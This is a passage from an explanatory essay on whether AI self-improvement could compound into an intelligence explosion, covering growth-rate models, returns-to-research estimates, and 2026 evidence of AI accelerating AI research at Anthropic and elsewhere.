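Each bit of outside data the program reads raises the bound by up to one bit. A gigabyte of laboratory results could add eight billion bits, compared with the hundred bits from running alone. Not all of this information need be useful, since a gigabyte of random noise would add as much algorithmic information as a gigabyte of discoveries. Extra computing power barely raises the bound, since doubling the number of steps adds only one bit, but it lets the program work out more of what its code and data already imply.

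Practical systems draw on outside information. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a small program, but it relies on test results from real software problems and on a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. The information limit does not prevent such a system from improving, though it suggests why progress may come to depend on new experiments once the system has exploited the information it already has.

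### A threshold of self-reference

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) argues that lasting self-improvement requires crossing a threshold similar to von Neumann's complexity threshold, below which machines can only build simpler machines. It hypothesizes that an AI system below this threshold can improve only partly, or with outside help, or at the risk of getting worse. The paper defines the threshold as an ability it calls introspection, rather than as a level of complexity, because nobody has a suitable measure of a language model's complexity. A system capable of introspection can obtain an adequate description of itself, simulate its own operation, and use the results to choose changes.

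The mathematical basis is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Roughly, for any procedure that takes the text of a program as input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. The procedure might be to print the text, which gives a quine, or to simulate the program and look for improvements. As in von Neumann's design, the resulting program has an active part and a description of that part. The paper proves that such programs can modify themselves completely and are equivalent, in a certain sense, to Gödel machines. It also proves that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

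The paper's evidence that current language models are below the threshold includes experiments in which models revise their own answers. The gains usually stop after a few rounds, and without reliable outside feedback, revision often makes the answers worse. Another sign is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety with each generation, although the paper treats this as a separate problem that would affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge. Language models also can't read their own weights while answering a question, and they do only a limited amount of computation for each word.

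These weaknesses are real, but the theorem doesn't show that introspection would fix them. It guarantees that self-describing programs exist, and such programs are easy to write. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read their own source code with an ordinary file viewer. Getting a program's description is much easier than knowing what to change in it. A full simulation may not help much either, since a program that simulates itself generally produces the result no sooner than it would by running.

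The paper says that complete and autonomous self-improvement may require introspection, but that systems below the threshold can improve with outside support. Much useful improvement is of this less ambitious kind. Engineers have made language models far better by trying changes and measuring the results, without being able to simulate the models in their heads. Natural selection produced human brains without any description of how brains work. An AI system could improve its successors in the same way, by running experiments on them. Its progress would then depend less on how well it understands itself than on how many experiments it can run and how good its tests are.

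## The mathematics of an intelligence explosion

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. In 2010 Chalmers isolated this question by breaking Good's argument into premises. Others have since modeled it with equations in which a small difference in one number separates an explosion from a slowdown.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

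1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

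One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise holds if AI comes from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm probably qualifies, but copying a brain neuron by neuron does not, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original.

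The argument depends most on its third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human makers. Chalmers assumes it will also be proportionally better at designing intelligent systems, so that its successor is another 10% more intelligent, and so on. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds at every step, the gains compound, and the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the human makers. If each gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on), the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those makers.

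The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these threats. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing designed the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. But this example covers a single step, and the thesis requires the tenth step to improve design ability as much as the first.

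A philosophy journal published 26 contributions on the paper, and Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none focused on the proportionality thesis. Later critics challenged the growth assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) calls them scientifically implausible and argues that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism.

### The growth exponent

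Most recent models of an intelligence explosion contain some version of this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*

*A* is the AI's ability, however one measures it, and the left-hand side is how fast it grows. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* describes how strongly current ability affects further growth. With *r* = 0, growth is linear and doesn't depend on ability. With *r* = ½ it is quadratic, and with *r* = 1 it is exponential. When *r* is above 1, growth ends in a finite-time singularity, as in the gelation formula *S* = 1/(1 − *t*), where *r* = 2.

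Doubling times make the three outcomes easier to compare. When *A* is twice as large, the next doubling requires twice the increase, but growth is 2*ʳ* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2*ʳ*, or 2^(1 − *r*), times as long as the one before. The results below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings | Years to infinity |
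|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 | 101 | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

In the last row, the doubling times form the series 1 + 0.871 + 0.758 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.871), or about 7.7 years. The twentieth doubling takes less than four weeks. But the three cases start out much alike. Their first two doublings take a total of 2.15, 2 and 1.87 years, a spread of about three months, which rough measurements of AI progress could easily miss.

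### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that several authors have since applied to AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out like this:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so with λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes a team of fixed size 1.4 times as long as the one before.

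If the number of human researchers stays constant, the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is less than 1, so progress slows. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to population growth, which kept adding researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. *A* stands for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research that a given quantity of computing power yields. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. With a quantity *C* of computing power, labour is *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

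d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1 + λ − β)

With *C* fixed, *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the contribution of extra researchers, after allowing for crowding, outweighs the extra difficulty. If λ = 0.6, there is an explosion when β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.1) and a slowdown when β = 0.7 (*r* = 0.9).

### The returns parameter

It is hard to measure λ and β separately. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson instead estimate how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. They call this number *r*, but this section uses *R* to distinguish it from the growth exponent *r*.

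In a toy model, one AI writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings then need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the infinite series of doublings is over in eight months. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is a factor of two, where *R* = 1. In these examples *R* is about 0.6 and 1.7.

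In Jones's model *R* = λ/β, which means that

*r* = 1 + β(*R* − 1)

*R* and the growth exponent pass 1 at the same moment, so either will show whether progress accelerates, but *R* alone doesn't determine how fast. If *R* = 2, the growth exponent is 1.5 when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but only 1.1 when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

For image recognition, data from the research group Epoch AI suggest an *R* of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements that the efficiency data miss, Eth and Davidson put *R* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing, because researchers have so far had more computing power for experiments every year. Ignoring crowding, each doubling takes twice as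 long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 30% less time at the top. The range therefore makes an explosion plausible but is far too wide to show whether one would happen.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Improvements made after the main training raise it to about 4. They then lower it three times, twice because hardware no longer grows and once because returns worsen over time. The result is close to the starting figure only because large upward and downward corrections, several of them guesses, roughly cancel.

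A median *R* of 1.2 is also less explosive than a growth exponent of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions include substantial crowding, and they treat computing power for experiments as a separate input that more researchers cannot fully replace. The resulting growth exponent is 1.05, so each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the last.

Their model also has a ceiling, beyond which software cannot improve. *R* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If *R* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on. They still estimate a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, when a large artificial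 workforce replaces the human one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *R* from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *R* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else limited progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

### Solomonoff's four years

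The best-known example of a finite-time singularity predates all of these estimates. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tried to date a series of future milestones in AI. As Ord retells it, the argument starts from the regular doubling of computer speed. Suppose a doubling takes two years of research, and AI systems running on the computers take over this research. Once they have doubled the speed, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months.

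2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, so the speed becomes infinite after four years and the growth exponent is 2. In Jones's terms, the model has λ = 1 (no crowding) and β = 0 (no increase in difficulty).

Adding some difficulty back changes the limit surprisingly little. Davidson has estimated that *R* for AI chips was about 5 between 2006 and 2022, though that may be somewhat too high. Without crowding, β is then 0.2, and the limit rises from four years to about 4.7.

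The weak point is the short time available for later doublings. In the original version, the thirtieth doubling takes about an eighth of a second. In that time the AI systems have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips and start running on them.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice an AI system has to finish some piece of work, such as a training run or a new chip, before anyone benefits from it. Ord therefore counts in whole cycles. *Aₙ* is the AI's ability after *n* cycles, and *Tₙ* is the generation time, the time the *n*th cycle takes. His theorem says that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

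- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite number.
- The gains in ability, added up in the same way, grow without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the total gain cannot exceed that sum, even after infinitely many cycles. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date and ability passes every level.

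Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum grows to infinity, though very slowly, and no singularity occurs even if every cycle multiplies *A* by 2*ᴬ*. If they are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they add up to 2, and ability reaches infinity even if each cycle adds just one point. A singularity depends mainly on how fast the cycles shrink. The size of the gains hardly matters as long as they don't dwindle too fast.

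It follows that a floor under the generation time rules out a singularity altogether. Take the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time in months and *A* starting at 1. The continuous version becomes infinite after one month. If the AI instead adds *A*² to its ability once a month, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and the next number has fourteen digits. This outruns every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. (Continuous equations can behave this way too. With d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, growth is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, but only a narrow range of formulas has this property.)

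Ord doubts that generation times can fall near zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's method of printing chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson had argued that training need not be a barrier, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Ord agrees that this would help for a while but expects training times to eventually stop falling.

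Growth can still be very fast if there is a floor on how short each improvement cycle can get. Suppose that each cycle makes an AI 20% better, that the first cycle takes six months, and that each one is 10% shorter than the last. With no floor, ability becomes infinite after five years. With a floor of one week, the cycles stop shrinking after about 4.8 years, when the AI is nearly 300 times as capable as at the start. It then improves exponentially by 20% a week, or about 13,000-fold a year. Ord expects a broadly similar pattern, in which a slow exponential driven by people gives way to a period of rising growth rates, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau.

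He also warns against reading too much into rising growth rates. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but growth that continued this way would never reach infinity. Data from a finite period can't show that a singularity is coming, or rule one out, without assumptions about what happens later. AI could also be dangerous without a singularity. If it made research ten times as fast, with no feedback, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

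### Efficiency and intelligence

In Jones's model as applied to AI, *A* stands for efficiency. When *A* rises, there are more artificial researchers, or the same ones work faster, but none of them becomes more intelligent, so Ord calls it a model of a "labour explosion". The model may still serve as a lower bound, because the artificial researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that treating all research as interchangeable units of labour has the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those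 tasks.

Efficiency alone runs into the tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the output of research can never exceed

*L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, AI that does half the tasks can raise output at most sixfold, however cheap it becomes. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

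Greater capability alone does not produce an intelligence explosion either. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same computing power has to be spread across all of them. A lab with 1,000 people and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 artificial researchers can at best double its output, even if AI can do every task.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and each has its own returns parameter. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of its annual growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled about every four months since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people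 could do before. After adjusting for the part of this trend that came from bigger computers, he gets a capability parameter of 3.45.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible input values, and both parameters exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so it is probably the bottleneck. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and settling that figure would remove almost half of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

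Even this model does not fully represent intelligence. It defines capability as the share of human research tasks that AI can also do, so capability cannot exceed 100%. If an AI became better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, that would count as a gain in efficiency rather than capability. The model also never reaches full automation, because some human tasks always remain.

One difficulty is that nobody knows what scale to use for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale. But the rating is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

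The choice of scale can therefore affect whether growth is faster than exponential. Ord notes that it often doesn't affect whether growth becomes infinite, because when a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. There are exceptions. For example, suppose *A* is the average time an AI works on a given kind of task before it makes a mistake. If *A* becomes infinite, the AI has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, as a pocket calculator has with sums, but this doesn't show how well it would do on harder tasks.

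Chalmers suggests doing without a general measure. The argument requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and some connection between that ability and others that people care about. This avoids the problem of scale but raises the question of what the connection is. Programming ability might grow explosively and improve mathematical ability too, while doing little for political judgement. Ord similarly observes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that even unlimited computing power might not help much where nobody can check the answer.

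### What the equations leave out

None of these authors expects anything to become infinite. In physics, a singularity usually marks the point where a model stops working, and Ord suggests reading these equations the same way. A curve that heads for infinity could describe AI progress well for a few years, and over an enormous range of ability, before some limit slows the growth.

Davidson and Houlden have tried to estimate how much AI software can improve before it reaches its limit. They put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ computing operations, and assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. Learning as efficiently as people do would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, and people are probably far from the best possible learners. Their range for the total improvement still available runs from 10⁶-fold to 10¹⁶-fold, and they describe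 much of it as guesswork. Progress could also stop well short of any physical limit, because neural networks may be an inefficient way to use chips, the data needed to learn some skills may not exist, or the systems may become too complicated to improve.

In a power law such as *kAʳ*, diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, so any plateau has to come from an extra term. The simplest equations omit constraints on research other than the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. The equations also leave out anyone's decision to stop, which Chalmers considers the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. People might prevent it, or the machines might see no advantage in building their own successors.

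The equations also do not clearly distinguish a faster mind from a better one. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the point in a 2012 response to him. Hutter argued that if a simulated society and its whole world ran faster and faster, the inhabitants would notice nothing unusual, because their clocks would speed up too.

Solomonoff's researchers are in much this position. Each doubling takes them two years of their own time. Measured in that time, progress is an ordinary exponential and the limit never arrives, since infinitely many of their years fit into four of ours. People outside would see an explosion, but no researcher would ever have to be more intelligent than the ones who began the work. A better mind would get more done in each of those years, for example by seeing which experiments were not worth running.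 The equations represent both faster thinking and better thinking as a larger *A*.

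## What current AI research shows about the feedback

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and progress at one leading company seems to have roughly doubled in speed. This is good evidence that the feedback in Good's argument exists, but much weaker evidence that it compounds, with each gain making the next one come sooner.

### Why code is a poor measure

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By September, Claude's share had passed 90%, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*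 (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock-market filing.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and people ask it for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Researchers also spend much of their time on work other than coding, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues.

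Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, worked out what the extra code might be worth. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and code output rises by a factor *M*, a standard economic formula gives the rise in a researcher's total output as

*U* = *M*^β

If half of research time goes to coding and code output rises eightfold, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. The formula sets σ, which measures how easily code can replace other research work in Tadepalli's model, to a middling value of 1. Kwa found that this choice hardly matters here, because any σ from 0.5 to 2 gives a gain between 2.75 and 2.91.

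The gain is that stable only because the rise happens to be eightfold. With a 45-fold rise, the same equations give a gain of about 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 12 if σ is 2. So the more code AI writes, the less we can infer about research from the amount of code.

Kwa settled on about 2.5, partly because AI code may be wordier. That figure applies only to researchers, but research also needs computing power. On one estimate he cites, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would make AI research and development as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast.

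### What Claude does in research

Some of Anthropic's tests are closer to actual research. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

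People still mostly decide what to work on. Anthropic took 129 points at which a researcher had made a wrong choice, showed Claude the work up to then and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The test shows that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's, because it only included cases where the researcher had chosen badly.

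Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "led" level, just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No category reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work was at least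 a collaboration between people and AI.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but a scale with steps can exaggerate a change. If many tasks are just below a step, a modest improvement in the model moves them all past it at once. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

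Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", including to train and evaluate future models. The statement shows how widely OpenAI uses AI, but not how much this speeds up its work. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

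### METR's assessment

A better measure is how fast the models improve, and staff estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute for it. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Reviewing a similar survey in May, METR (2026) judged that it provided little evidence, because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

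From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees, at the company's invitation and without payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

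The estimate is highly uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

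In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

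If overall progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more, since their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary gain at very roughly tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
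2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain has to be larger still.

Other estimates of the gain needed to double progress vary widely. Kwa's figures imply about 3.5-fold, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about fivefold. Anthropic had said doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it then observed, which Redwood Research reads as about 40-fold. Anthropic staff now informally report about 12-fold. If METR is right about the doubling, Anthropic's earlier estimate was probably far too high, and progress would speed up noticeably with much less help from AI than the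 company thought.

### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Twenty researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles.

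They disagreed about what would follow, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased models, but their employers' value depends on rapid progress. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would make any acceleration harder for outsiders to see.

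The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, found some of them through papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through referrals and personal contacts. The interviews are more useful as a record of how insiders reason than as a poll of the field.

### The case against compounding

In 2017, before today's coding agents, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made an early version of the argument that self-improvement will run into diminishing returns. Thorstad has since developed it with evidence from other fields. For example, keeping up the steady doubling in the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also stresses bottlenecks. If one essential step can't go faster, speeding up the others soon stops helping.

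The returns parameter *R* measures whether a growing AI workforce can outweigh diminishing returns. The technologist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the feedback falls well short. He estimates from the best current data that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One way to picture this is as a chain reaction. Suppose that each unit of progress produces, through AI's help with research, only another fifth of a unit, which produces a fifth of that, and so on. The total is

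1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

If the fraction is a tenth instead of a fifth, the total is about 1.11. AI would then boost every improvement people make but could not keep progress going without people.

Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. He argues that impressive benchmark scores overstate ability in real research, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep their present pace. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report from November is evidence against that claim, though much of the improvement could come from growing resources rather than a self-sustaining loop.

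The most specific bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and even an unlimited supply of capable programs would not increase the number of chips. How much this matters again depends on σ, here between researchers and computing power. Suppose the two contribute equally at the start and the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is 1, a hundred times as much research labour gives ten times the output. If σ is 0.5, even infinite labour can only double the output. If σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of chips also grows.

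Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model σ is about 2.6, which means researchers can readily replace computing power and there is no ceiling, but in their other model it is about zero, which means researchers can't replace computing power at all.

The two models give different results because they measure experiments differently. The basic model includes all the computing power available for research. As computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. The other model assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest models of its day. If a company has a hundred times as much computing power but its largest models also take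 a hundred times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments. In this model, the number of experiments per researcher hardly changed with their cost, which suggests that researchers and experiments have to increase together.

Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to show which model is right. The disagreement is over whether small experiments show what will work in large AI models.

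METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This offers some support for the view that gains will compound. But because Anthropic's computing power keeps growing, the finding doesn't show that software could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

### Three replies about computing power

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed, and there are three main replies to the objection.

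One way to run more experiments is to make each one smaller. If each is a hundredth of the size, a company can run a hundred times as many with the same computing power. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and further research could improve these predictions. However, some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and nobody knows how often this happens.

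AI could also choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Better choices save computing power, but only up to a point. If one experiment in ten is worth running, perfect judgement would allow at most ten times as many useful experiments with the same computing power.

The third reply is that AI could make the research workforce much larger. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. But these artificial researchers and their experiments would both need chips. If σ is near zero, most of the researchers would be waiting for computing power to run experiments. A huge workforce therefore helps mainly if it finds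 ways to learn more from each experiment, so this reply depends on the other two.

Ord thinks training runs set a minimum generation time, and none of these replies removes that limit. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

### Can optimisation produce new concepts?

Klainerman has a different objection, which would hold even with unlimited chips. AI systems improve by optimising a goal that people give them, such as predicting the next word or making code run faster. He argues that the great advances in science came from changing the framework instead of searching within it, and asks what goal an optimiser could have followed from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. AI also learns from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to them. He therefore expects major advances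 in AI to keep depending on people.

The best evidence against his view comes from mathematics, and he describes it himself. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The work reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents. On 6 October, the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from many fields of mathematics.

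Klainerman accepts that many of these results are correct, but points out that a proof can succeed by introducing a new concept, extending existing methods, or relying on computations that were previously out of reach. If even one of the AI proofs contains a new concept, the strong form of the objection, that optimisation can only rearrange what people already know, is false. Solving a problem does not by itself show that the proof contains a new concept.

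A weaker form of this argument would still hold even then. Klainerman compares two mathematicians who studied equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves them. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that changed all of algebra. Solving a famous open problem is closer to Abel's achievement, since people have already posed the question and defined its terms. It does not show that AI can decide, as Galois did, which new questions researchers should ask.

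But optimisation has produced the ability to change frameworks at least once. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. It never selected for algebra or relativity specifically, yet it produced brains that invented both. An optimiser can therefore produce a mind that changes frameworks even if its goal does not describe the new one.

AI research may also need such changes less often than physics does. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude does this well. If Klainerman is right and only people can supply the rare big ideas, AI could still greatly speed up the work between them. Progress would then level off whenever a framework stopped yielding results, until someone thought of the next one.

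### Telling a speed-up from compounding

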